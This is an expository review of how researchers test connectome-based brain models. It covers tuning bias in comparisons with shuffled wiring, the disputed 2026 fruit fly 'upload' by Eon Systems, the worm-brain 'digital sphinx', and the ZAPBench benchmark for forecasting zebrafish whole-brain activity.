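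In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Yeyuan Liu of the University of Virginia identifies a flaw in many of these comparisons. Modellers often adjust the unmeasured physiology until the model works with the measured wiring, then use the same settings for the shuffled wirings. Liu separates three comparisons:

- shared tuning, in which the shuffled wirings inherit settings that worked for the measured wiring
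- separate tuning, in which each wiring gets the settings that suit it best
- separate tuning within measured limits, in which each wiring gets its best settings from among those that independent experiments allow

Suppose that the only unmeasured quantity is how easily one type of cell fires, and that the two wirings score as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Excitability | Measured wiring | Shuffled wiring |
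|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The measured and shuffled wirings both average 0.75, so neither is better overall. A modeller who requires the measured wiring to score at least 0.80 will choose low excitability. If the shuffled wiring is then tested at the same setting, the measured wiring wins by 0.30. If each wiring is tuned separately, they tie at 0.90. If experiments show that the cells' real excitability is medium or high, the shuffled wiring wins, with a best score of 0.90 against 0.75 for the measured wiring.

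Liu also derives the size of this false lead. If two wirings are equally good, their scores follow bell curves, and the modeller keeps only the settings at which the measured wiring scores well, its expected lead is

bias = σ(1 − ρ)λ.

Here σ is the spread of scores across settings, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ rises as the modeller keeps fewer settings. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, keeping the best half of the settings gives a false lead of 0.04, and keeping the best tenth gives 0.09.

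As a check, Liu labelled one shuffled wiring "real" and compared it with other shuffles of the same kind. With shared tuning, the mislabelled wiring had an average lead of between 0.015 and 0.18 in each of the six kinds of shuffle, although one of the smaller leads could be chance. Separate tuning doesn't have this bias, but a wiring's performance may then depend on physiology the animal doesn't have.

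### Two claims that hold and one that reverses

Liu applied these comparisons to models of two fly circuits, both built from FlyWire's synapse counts. The first is the mushroom body, where Kenyon cells send signals about a smell to output neurons, which influence whether the fly approaches or avoids it. Some dopamine neurons respond to reward and others to punishment, and their dopamine weakens the synapses from active Kenyon cells to particular output neurons. The model learned 60 smells in sequence, each paired at random with reward or punishment, and Liu scored its accuracy at the end. Liu ran it with 200 combinations of values for seven unmeasured quantities.

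The other circuit tracks which way the fly is facing. A bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns, and stays in place when the fly stands still in the dark. Liu tested whether a model of 155 of these neurons could hold its bump without input, using 400 combinations of values for six quantities.

The table shows how far the measured wiring led the shuffled one. Scores in the two circuits are on different scales.

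| What Liu shuffled | Shared tuning | Separate tuning | Separate tuning within measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Wiring of the whole head-direction circuit | +0.72 | +0.61 | no measurement available |
| Wiring from Kenyon cells to output neurons | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The dopamine result is robust. The model learned adequately at 95 of the 200 settings. The measured wiring was clearly better at 88% of those 95, and the shuffled wiring was never clearly better. The head-direction result is even stronger. The measured circuit held a bump of activity at 42% of settings, while the fully rewired circuits never did.

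The result for the Kenyon cells depends almost entirely on which of them are active. A subtype called α′β′ makes up 17.7% of Kenyon cells. The model with measured wiring learns worse as the α′β′ share of active cells rises. The shuffled wirings mix the outputs of all subtypes, so the share does not affect how well those versions learn. Tuning the model until it learns therefore favours a low α′β′ share, at which the measured wiring outperforms the shuffled wirings.

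In living flies, however, the α′β′ cells seem to be the most excitable subtype, so they should make up more than 17.7% of the active cells. When Liu applied this as the measured limit, the measured wiring went from leading the shuffled wiring to trailing it. The same happened in a second run with new settings and new shuffles, where the measured wiring led by 0.12 with shared tuning but trailed by 0.07 within the measured limit.

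These results do not show that the fly's wiring is worse than random. We can learn little about the fly from comparing wirings when the model fails at the fly's own activity levels. Published imaging suggests that a smell activates about 30% of α′β′ cells but only 7 to 10% of the other two subtypes, which puts the α′β′ share of active cells at about 44%. Liu ran 120 settings around this value. The model with the measured wiring learned adequately at one of them, and its final accuracy was 51%, where guessing would give 50%. Real flies learn about smells, so the model must be missing something, perhaps a form of inhibition that affects the subtypes differently.

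When Liu exchanged the outputs of Kenyon cells only within their own subtype, the scores hardly changed, so even the winning margin of 0.09 was not evidence about individual connections. This matters for emulation because a particular fly's memories presumably lie in the connections that such a shuffle exchanges, and this test of learning new smells is insensitive to them.

### Unfair starts in flyvis

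Measured wiring can outperform random wiring because of the parameters the models start from. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) compared flyvis with networks that had the same number of neurons and connections but random wiring. When both started from parameters previously fitted to the real wiring, the error after five training steps was 0.514 for the real wiring and 0.698 for the random wiring. When both started from the same random parameters, the gap in error disappeared. The real wiring still produced slightly less neural activity than the random wiring, but this difference disappeared when it was compared with a degree-preserving shuffle.

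Dhiman's experiment shows convincingly that the start was unfair, but it is weak evidence that the fly's wiring doesn't matter. Training lasted only five or ten steps, whereas the original flyvis models needed about 250,000. After five steps from the random start, the real and degree-preserving networks both had errors of about 0.52. If the program averaged the error over the two coordinates of the motion direction, as is usual, a network that always answered zero would have an error of 0.50, so probably neither had learned the task. The shuffle was also mild. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps, each changing two of the network's 1.5 million connections, so at least two-thirds of the wiring stayed as it was.

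Liu tested the same bias by reversing the direction of every connection's offset across the fly's eye, which is equivalent to rotating the circuit by 180 degrees. The rotated network should do the motion task nearly as well as the original if its decoder accounts for the rotation. But with the original's parameters and decoder, its error was 32% higher than the original's, while a shuffle that destroyed the shape of the neurons' receptive fields raised the error by only 7%. This wrong ranking persisted after 20,000 rounds of further training. Retraining a control from the real wiring's solution is therefore a biased test, even when the retraining is fairly long.

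### What the shuffle destroys

A fair comparison can still mislead if the shuffle changes something other than the feature being tested. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) simulated populations of foraging animals whose brains were compressed versions of the fly connectome, and let their parameters evolve for 600 generations. Other populations, which evolved with shuffled brains, ended up fitter.

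The shuffled networks had an advantage because shuffling created a shortcut from smell receptors to the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. In the fly, only 0.012% of the receptors' output goes directly to these command neurons. Standard shuffles raise this to more than 10%, and a direct route from smell to movement happens to be useful in Park's simulated world. The connectome roughly tied with shuffles that left all connections from sensory neurons and to command neurons unchanged. Adding the shortcut to the connectome made it fitter in all ten repeats.

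Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) found the opposite in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*. They used the male fly's whole connectome to set which units in an artificial network could connect, then trained the strength of every connection. They trained the shuffled networks separately in the same way. On sums with answers up to 100, the fly wiring got 92.8% of unseen examples right, compared with 67.9% for the degree-preserving shuffles. In a language task, networks had to match two sequences of touches on a fly's legs with the correct descriptions. The fly wiring scored 61.6% and the shuffles 44.2%. In a larger comparison on that task, the fly wiring beat all 20 shuffles.

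These are large differences, and fitting each network separately avoids the worst of the bias that Liu describes. But about 30% of the fly's connections run both ways between two neurons, compared with 0.5% in the shuffles, and signals can pass back and forth along them. Cho and colleagues suggest testing shuffles that preserve these two-way connections. If those did equally well, the benefit would come from a general statistic of fly wiring, which a designer could copy without a connectome. The trained network also ignores synapse counts and lets any connection excite or inhibit, so its success at arithmetic is not evidence that it works like a fly's brain.

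Two studies help separate the effects of general connection statistics from those of the exact wiring. In *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, Therianos (2026) simulated the 2,825-neuron core of a fly larva's connectome without fitting any neuron's properties. Shuffled versions with similar numbers and strengths of connections gave a similar overall response, but the exact wiring determined where the input went and which neurons drove the strongest activity patterns. In *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026) used networks based on maps of human brain regions and found that standard shuffles also change which connection carries which strength. Depending on the shuffle, this change in strengths accounted for 40 to 79% of the apparent advantage of adult wiring.

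### Errors in the map itself

All of these tests treat the measured wiring as correct. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) compared nine versions of the head-direction circuit. Four came from different flies. The other five were alternative reconstructions of the circuit in three of those flies, made with a different synapse detector, more or less proofreading, or different rules for discarding weak connections.

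The team measured how far apart two versions of the circuit were by comparing how connection strength varies with the angle between two neurons on the ring. Circuits from different flies were 0.108 to 0.212 apart. Two synapse detectors applied to the same images of one fly gave circuits 0.084 to 0.090 apart, about four-fifths of the smallest difference between flies. One detector is an older design and the test covers only one fly, so the figure may not be typical. Still, a difference between two connectomes may come as much from the software as from the flies.

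Yad and Nabila then trained networks on the wiring of each of the four flies to remember a heading. The networks were accurate to within about 1.6 degrees, but raising or lowering all connection strengths by 1% increased the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. To hold a bump still, a network has to keep its activity almost exactly constant from one step to the next. A pattern that shrinks by 1% per step loses about a third of its size in 40 steps, and one that grows by 1% per step becomes about 50% larger.

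Networks this delicate could not survive a move to another fly's wiring. The median error was between 82 and 92 degrees, and guessing gives 90. Adding random noise during training made the networks sturdier but less precise, with errors of about 12 degrees even on their own wiring. The team moved these sturdier networks to new versions of the circuit, then refitted about 30 numbers, one gain for each cell type:

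| What changed | Median error before refitting | Median error after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for discarding weak connections, same fly | 45° | 8° |
| Synapse detector, same fly | 83° | 61° |
| Fly | 88° | 57° |

Refitting the parameters corrected the small differences but not those caused by a new detector or a new fly. Parameters fitted to one reconstruction may therefore not suit another of the same brain, even a better one. Similarly, Minnick and colleagues found that the synapse strength Shiu and colleagues had used no longer made the sugar pathway work in another fly's map.

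The real compass may not need such fine tuning, because vision keeps correcting its drift. In imaging data from 15 flies, Yad and Nabila found that over 40 seconds the bump drifted from the fly's true heading about eight times as much in darkness as with a bright landmark.

Yad and Nabila's work also qualifies Liu's strongest result. Liu varied six quantities that applied to whole groups of neurons, and no rewired circuit held a bump. In the networks Yad and Nabila describe, training adjusted the gain of every neuron, and even thoroughly shuffled wiring could hold a heading, although it stored headings on a distorted loop rather than a round ring. In an earlier study, Yad found that the measured wiring beat 24 of 30 degree-preserving shuffles, which is not enough to rule out chance. Whether the measured wiring is necessary depends partly on how freely the modeller may adjust the neurons,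 and only measurements of real neurons can set that limit.

### Measurements that could settle the question

Liu calculated whether measuring a single unknown quantity could reverse a result. Of 52 combinations of a claim and an unmeasured quantity, only two allowed a reversal, and both involved the α′β′ share of active Kenyon cells. A share below about 15% would favour the measured wiring, and one above about 22% would favour the shuffled wiring. The imaging estimate of 44% is well above both thresholds, so researchers need a model that can learn at that value more than they need a finer measurement. For the compass, Yad and Nabila recommend reconstructing the same fly several times and combining a connectome with recordings from the same animal.

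Recordings of undisturbed activity do not establish which neurons drive which, so a model fitted to them also needs testing against stimulation. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes networks fitted to electrode recordings and then tested on trials in which light switched some neurons on or off. Standard networks predicted these trials poorly. Some biological constraints, such as structured connections between excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved the predictions.

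Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose measuring the effects directly. The effectome is their name for a table of how strongly each neuron affects every other in a living brain. An experimenter would make a laser flicker at random on neuron X, which carries a light-sensitive protein, while recording X and another neuron, Y. The effect of X on Y is then

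effect = Cov(Y, L) / Cov(X, L),

where L is the laser's brightness, Y is measured one moment later, and Cov, the covariance, measures how much two quantities vary together. If a unit of light raises X's activity by 2 and Y's by 1, the effect of X on Y is 0.5. A hidden neuron that drives both X and Y doesn't distort the answer, because its activity is unrelated to the random flicker. Economists use the same method, called instrumental variables, when they cannot run a controlled experiment.

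A fly has more than ten billion possible pairs of neurons, too many to estimate every pair's effects from scratch. But only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so Pospisil and colleagues use the connectome as a first guess, which assumes that unconnected neurons have no direct effect on each other. The estimates can depart from this guess if the data contradict it. In simulations, this reduced the error at least tenfold for the same amount of data.

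They also used the connectome to choose where to start. In a simple linear model of the brain, each of the ten strongest activity patterns came mostly from about 50 neurons, so experimenters could study one small circuit at a time, in different flies. But the patterns weaken slowly, and the thousandth is still about a tenth as strong as the first, so a full account of the brain's activity might take a great many experiments.

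Pospisil and colleagues tested the method only in simulations. Using it in a real fly would require recording the voltage of many neurons at once, stimulating each one independently on the timescale at which neurons interact, and matching every cell to the connectome. In 2024 each technique existed, but nobody had combined them in a fly. The effects would probably change with the brain's state, since a neuron close to its threshold responds more to the same input. Experimenters would have to repeat the measurements to learn how a circuit behaves when the fly is hungry, walking or asleep.

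## The fruit fly "upload" of 2026 and the worm brain that walked a fly

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." His co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross had already posted a video in which a virtual fly walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, and then eats. He called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". At that point, according to The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), the only evidence was two short videos, with no paper or detailed account of the methods.

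Andregg also cited "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining it. The number probably comes from tests of Shiu and colleagues' brain model before it had a body, in which 91% of its checkable predictions were correct. Philip Shiu is now head of engineering at Eon. On 10 March the company published a technical post that is much more cautious than the announcement. Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from that post.

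### How the virtual fly works

Eon Systems describes the project as an integration of existing models. It connects Shiu and colleagues' brain model, a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The physics engine MuJoCo calculates the forces on the body and its contacts with the ground.

Eon's software repeats four steps:

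1. Events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons. Sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. The software reads the activity of a few output neurons. Most are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. oDN1 sets forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, another group triggers grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding.
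4. Controllers turn these commands into joint movements for the next 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.

The walking is produced by a separate controller, not the brain model. When oDN1 fires, the controller works out which legs to lift and how far to bend each joint. Eon took it, with slight changes, from NeuroMechFly, and it had already learned to imitate real flies' steps. In a living fly, the nerve cord coordinates the legs, but the FlyWire map doesn't include the cord. Eon compares the descending neurons it reads to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict a lot about the car without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to predict where a fly will go, but Eon reads only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons.

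Eon's team also had to decide how strongly each stimulus should activate the sensory neurons, and how much a descending neuron's firing should change, say, the turning speed. Connectomes don't contain these links, so the team set them by hand, "somewhat arbitrarily" according to the post.

According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the brain activity shown beside the fly in the video comes from flyvis, the motion-vision model by Lappalainen and colleagues. Eon fed flyvis's activity into the matching neurons of the brain model, but this input had little effect on the fly's behavior, so the post calls it "decorative". In the brain model, neurons that detect looming objects do activate neurons for escape, but Eon had not yet given the body an escape response.

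### Would a script have done as well?

A program could probably make a very similar video with three rules: groom when dusty, feed when touching sugar, and otherwise walk towards the food. The controllers already contain the fly-like movements, so anything that triggers the right one at the right time will look like a fly. Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, argues that even a random signal or another animal's brain could pass for a fly, because the controllers turn a noisy or badly timed command into a clean step. It adds that the virtual world may be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment.

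The brain model may still have contributed something. The signal from sugar to MN9 passes through measured wiring, and Shiu and colleagues had tested that pathway in living flies. But the video can't show how much the wiring contributed, since Eon released no comparison with a script or a brain model with shuffled wiring.

Fly neuroscientists were also unimpressed. Alexander Bates of Harvard Medical School told The Verge that the virtual fly's behaviour needed to be compared with real data on clearly defined measures, and pointed out that "the fly does not fly". Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said that the map lacks details such as neurotransmitters and the strength of connections. He is right about strength, but the model does include neurotransmitters, though only as software predictions.

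Andregg stood by the claim. He told The Verge that he sees "different levels" of uploading rather than an all-or-nothing achievement, and that much more work remains. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Shiu agreed the system is not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

Andregg has a point that uploading can come in degrees, since Sandberg and Bostrom also described levels of success. But even their modest level requires generally brain-like activity, and Shiu and colleagues' network has no activity until someone stimulates it. If any model with measured wiring counts as a partial upload, then that network was one in 2024, and so was flyvis. "Upload" would then no longer distinguish an emulation from any other connectome-constrained model.

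### The digital sphinx

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the critics' point with a working model that connects a simulated fly body to the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons and no legs, whereas a fly has nearly 400 motor neurons for its legs alone.

The body was flybody, with 148 sensor readings for the position and movement of its parts and 42 motors to move its six legs. The team mixed the sensor readings in random proportions and sent the mixtures to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. Activity then spread through the worm's network, whose connection strengths came from synapse counts and neurotransmitters. Finally, an artificial neural network called the motor decoder converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. In outline,

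forces = D(C(R(s))),

where s stands for the sensor readings, R for the random mixing, C for the worm's connectome and D for the decoder.

Brunton and colleagues trained only the decoder, D. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to earn more reward, and rewarded D for matching the joint movements of real walking flies. D can compensate for almost anything R and C do to the signal, as long as enough information about the legs survives.

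The model walked very much like a fly. The worm's neurons fired in regular cycles, but only because the stepping legs kept sending them cyclic signals. Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless and think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well.

Evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trained decoder would produce realistic walking 95% of the time with a faithful fly brain and 90% of the time with an unfaithful one. Realistic walking would then raise the odds that the brain is faithful by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Before the sphinx, someone might have guessed that a decoder would almost never produce realistic walking with an unfaithful brain.

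The sphinx differs from Eon's system. Eon says its walking controllers were trained beforehand and linked to the brain model by hand, but The Transmitter reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to connect the parts. Either way, the realistic gait comes from a component trained on real flies.

*eLife* published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 with three referees' reports. The editors judged the evidence for its basic claim solid, but the referees had reservations. One pointed out that the team never tried a random or shuffled network in place of the worm's, so the claim that one would do as well is still a conjecture. Two noted that worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so their wiring may supply something useful for walking. Rhythmic behaviour may also be an easy case, and one referee expected visual navigation to be harder to get from a worm's wiring. The same referee asked how anyone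 could have discovered that the model was meaningless if it had used a fly's connectome and sensible sensory links. This is the hardest question for Eon and the rest of the field, because a model with the right animal's wiring can fail in the same way without looking absurd.

Within days of the male connectome's release in September, Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that hobbyists were training it to play Doom and Super Mario 64. But *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* reported that most of the demos for which Mineault (2026) could find code lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

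### Models that train nothing

Some 2026 studies still train the network. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the fly brain's connectome as the layout of a controller and trained it by reinforcement learning to move a simulated fly. The controller needed less practice than those with other layouts. This suggests that the wiring is a useful design, but it doesn't show that the trained network works like a fly's brain.

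Other groups leave the connection strengths as measured and compare the result with rewired versions. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits of two male flies' nerve cords, with about 10,000 neurons each and no body. They stimulated a pair of descending neurons that starts forward walking, then recorded the motor neurons. Each leg joint has muscles that extend it and muscles that flex it, and in walking the two sets take turns. The team scored this alternation as

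S = average of −ρ(extensor activity, flexor activity),

where ρ is the correlation over time and the average covers 20 pairs of opposing muscle groups. A pair counts as zero if either group is barely active. S is positive when opposing muscles alternate and negative when they pull together.

Rhythm was common among the rewired networks. For one fly, 9 of 30 were at least as rhythmic as the real network, and for the other, 14 of 30 were. But none alternated as well, even though every network, real or rewired, ran at whichever of 132 settings gave it the highest alternation score. The real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, and the best rewired ones scored 0.14 and 0.08. When the team swapped inputs between opposing muscle groups while barely changing the total input to each motor neuron, the scores fell to about −0.08 and −0.10. The referees' suspicion about rhythm therefore seems justified, and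 a rhythmic gait is a poor test.

Minnick and colleagues put their untrained brain-and-cord network into the NeuroMechFly body and had it search for 32 odour sources in nine arenas with walls. It reached 95% of them, compared with 18% when its connections were shuffled in a way that kept each neuron's number of connections the same. This looks like strong evidence that the wiring makes navigation possible.

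However, the turns depended on a rule that the team wrote by hand. The legs on the side with the stronger smell take shorter steps, which turns the fly towards it. The size of those steps is multiplied by

1 − 0.8 × |e| × v,

where e is the difference in smell between left and right, from −1 to 1. The network supplies only v, the balance between output neurons of the mushroom body that favour approach and those that favour avoidance. It was 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the shuffled wiring. At the largest difference in smell, the shuffled fly's steps on that side keep 91% of their size, while the intact fly's shrink to the permitted minimum of 30%. The shuffled fly hardly turns.

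Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt this system and then fixed v at 1 for every network. The table gives the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

| Network | Minnick and colleagues | Muñoz Arias's rebuild | Rebuild with v fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body disconnected | 3.45 | 2.7 | 24.8 |

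With v fixed, the wiring made no useful difference. Without the smell rule, even the fly with the real wiring found only 1.9 sources, no better than wandering at random. The rebuild scored lower than the original, perhaps partly because Muñoz Arias had to guess some details, but the pattern is clear. Minnick and colleagues had found something similar when they fixed v in a smaller test, and they state that their experiments don't show that the connectome computes the turn. The wiring does supply a reliable signal to approach.

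Muñoz Arias also ran the brain-and-cord connectomes of a female and a male fly in simulated bodies, without a rule of this kind. Sugar on the mouthparts made both extend the proboscis. When a leg joint was pushed, the circuits resisted, and this reflex persisted under 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles, including replacing them with electric motors. Neither network could hold the body up or walk on six legs. Sugar under the feet never activated MN9 in either network, although it makes living flies extend the proboscis. Eon's post lists contact with the legs as a trigger for feeding, so Eon would need to show how that signal triggers feeding in its own model.

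The feeding result doesn't test a particular fly's connections either, because MN9 kept firing when Muñoz Arias shuffled connections among neurons of the same type. MN9 almost stopped firing when he kept the connections but shuffled their synapse counts.

### Tests that would support a claim of emulation

The easiest test is to keep the body and its links to the brain unchanged and replace the brain with a shuffled connectome, a random network or a short script. If the fly still forages, the brain model was not responsible. If the fly stops foraging, the brain model passes, but this result is less conclusive because the test can only examine the signals between brain and body, which in Minnick and colleagues' navigation test were mostly a single number.

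Another check is to record the commands from a successful run and play them back from a slightly different starting direction, ignoring the brain's live output. Minnick and colleagues' fly then reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% when it could respond to its surroundings. Muñoz Arias's female fly, steering through descending neurons alone, reached 5.0 of 32 sources in live runs and 4.4 on playback, so it was making little or no use of smell.

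These tests measure behaviour, but emulation also requires the right neural activity. The Carboncopies Foundation proposes checking whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns and sequences as a living fly's, including when the fly has no task. For example, the compass neurons should hold a bump of activity that follows the fly's heading, and responses should change with internal states such as hunger. Shiu and colleagues' network would fail the no-task comparison because it is silent. Researchers can also silence the same neuron in the model and the fly and compare the effects. Preferably, the neuron's role is still unknown, so that the builders cannot have tuned the model to the answer.

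An upload of a particular fly would also have to carry that fly's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested training an animal before scanning it, which would test this directly. A model of a fly that had learned to avoid an odour should also avoid it, while a model of an untrained fly should not. Eon's system could not be tested this way because it combines one fly's brain map with a visual model averaged from other reconstructions and a body scanned from a different fly.

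## Whole-brain activity in the larval zebrafish

Researchers can film nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, cell by cell, and then map the wiring of that same brain. The larva is transparent, so a microscope can film its neurons through the skin, and its brain is small enough for an electron microscope to image in full. The zebrafish is also a vertebrate, so it is more closely related to humans than a fly is. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) states that the larval zebrafish is the only vertebrate in which researchers can currently record whole-brain activity at the level of single cells.

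ZAPBench (Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark) is a public recording and a forecasting contest based on it. Google Research built it with Harvard University and the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia. Modellers receive a stretch of recorded activity and predict what each neuron will do next.

### The recording

The recording comes from one six-day-old fish. The team paralysed it, fixed it under a microscope and projected moving patterns beneath it. Electrodes on the tail picked up the nerve signals that would have made the fish swim. In some parts of the experiment, software moved the patterns in response to those signals, so the paralysed fish could swim through a virtual world. A thin sheet of laser light swept through the brain while a camera filmed the glow of a calcium indicator. Each sweep took 0.914 seconds, and two hours of filming produced 7,879 three-dimensional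 images.

Software then outlined 71,721 neurons and measured how bright each one was in every image, relative to its recent baseline:

activity = (F − F₀) / F₀.

F is the brightness and F₀ is the baseline, so a value of 0.10 means that the neuron is 10% brighter than its baseline.

The recording is nearly complete, but the microscope could not reach some cells on the underside of the brain. At one image every 0.9 seconds, the recording is also about a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest spiking.

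### The task and its scoring

A model receives either the last 4 images (about four seconds) or the last 256 (about four minutes) and predicts every neuron's activity in each of the next 32 images (about half a minute). It may also use the neurons' positions and the stimulus, including what is about to appear.

The fish experienced nine conditions, including flashes, rotating stripes and darkness. The team split the data from eight of them into 70% for training, 10% for choosing between models and 20% for testing. They used the ninth, TAXIS, only for testing. In TAXIS, the left and right halves of the fish's view switched between light and dark.

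The score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between predicted and recorded activity over all neurons and starting times. Two simple baselines need no training. The mean baseline repeats each neuron's recent average. The stimulus baseline uses each neuron's average response at the same point in other repeats of the stimulus.

Suppose a neuron's last four values are 0.10, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.16 (the numbers here are invented). The mean baseline predicts 0.13 for every later step. A trained model might do this:

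| Steps ahead | Recorded | Mean baseline | Its error | Model | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Over the three steps, the model's average error is 0.017 and the baseline's is 0.030, but by the third step the baseline is ahead.

For comparison, *Aster* (2026) reports a one-step error of 0.0182 for the best human-designed model for ZAPBench, or about 1.8% of a neuron's baseline brightness. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can score well on a quiet neuron by predicting that it will stay quiet. Nobody knows how low the error could go, because the fish saw too few repeats of each stimulus for the kind of noise correction that the mouse studies used. The measure also favours cautious forecasts, since the guess that minimises absolute error is the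 median of the possible outcomes, and a model that always predicts it will miss most sudden bursts.

### How far ahead the forecasts hold up

Lueckmann and colleagues tested four models that use the neurons' extracted activity and a video model that predicts the three-dimensional film directly. Averaged over the eight conditions, most beat the baselines. With only four seconds of history, however, much of the advantage disappeared by the end of the half-minute prediction period. At the last step, only 53 of 120 test results beat the stimulus baseline. Four minutes of history improved the later predictions, but this may be partly because many of the stimuli repeat about once a minute, so the model could pick up the cycle.

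Information about other neurons helped surprisingly little. Models that forecast each neuron from its own past did about as well as a model that could combine all of them. The video model was an exception when it was given a short history. Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* that its error one step ahead was about 8% lower than the best other model's, and 6% lower in the unseen TAXIS condition. It had no advantage in TAXIS when forecasting further ahead.

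To find the source of this gain, Immer and colleagues made an artificial film in which each cell had a single uniform brightness. The video model did just as well on it. When they gave each cell the activity of another cell chosen at random, the error over the whole half-minute rose from 0.0267 to 0.0272. The model was therefore using relationships between neighbouring cells, but this lowered its error by only about 2%.

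AI systems have since designed models that match or beat the video model. *Aster* describes one that reached the same one-step error with 190 times less computing. Google's own system, described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), reduced the error by about 3%, to 0.0176.

### Forecasting without the stimulus

The mouse twin predicts responses to a film, while a forecaster predicts the brain's future activity from its recent activity. A forecaster can therefore also be applied to a fish in the dark or to brain areas that no stimulus controls directly. But because calcium signals change slowly, it can score well just by predicting that each neuron's activity will stay the same.

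Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, found that a correct model can forecast poorly if it isn't given the animal's visual input. They used a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit of 36 units that turns visual motion into swimming commands. A forecaster given the circuit's true equations and past activity, but no visual input, did worse than the mean baseline. Without input, the circuit's activity dies away, so the forecaster predicted a decline. But moving patterns kept the activity going in the simulated fish, which was closer to the mean baseline's prediction of continued activity. When the forecaster also received the visual input, its error fell almost to zero.

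A benchmark based only on past activity could therefore rank an accurate brain model below a simple average. ZAPBench avoids this in part by letting models use the stimulus. But the one trained model in the original comparison that relied on the stimulus did badly on TAXIS, because its training data did not include that stimulus.

### What pooling animals gains

Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* that developers built most foundation models of neural activity mainly for decoding, which means working out what an animal is doing or seeing from its neural activity. POYO, for example, decodes from electrode recordings and treats every spike as a separate piece of input. POYO+ extends it to calcium recordings from mice. Another decoder, POSSM, transferred what it had learned from monkeys to humans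 after its whole network was trained further.

POCO is a forecaster. Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *POCO*, trained it on calcium recordings from zebrafish, mice and the worm *C. elegans*. A small network forecasts each neuron from its own past, and a second network summarises the activity of the whole population and uses the summary to adjust each forecast. They scored it against the simplest possible forecast, which copies the last recorded value:

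score = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error of copying).

A score of 0 means the model is no better than copying, and 1 is perfect. The table shows scores over 16 steps for the three datasets where the effects of pooling are easiest to compare. For the zebrafish, the model predicted 512 shared patterns of activity, not single neurons.

| Recordings | Trained on one session | Trained on all sessions in the dataset | Trained on all three species |
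|---|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish | 0.433 | 0.440 | 0.441 |
| Mouse | 0.415 | 0.420 | 0.403 |
| Worm | 0.079 | 0.213 | 0.252 |

In a second zebrafish dataset, pooling sessions helped more, raising the score from 0.466 to 0.525. The worm's large gain is less impressive than it looks, because the small network alone scored 0.274 when trained on all the worm sessions. The small network also forecast single zebrafish neurons about as well as POCO, scoring 0.417 against POCO's 0.429 in one dataset and 0.254 against 0.251 in the other. As in ZAPBench, a neuron's own past supplied nearly all the useful information.

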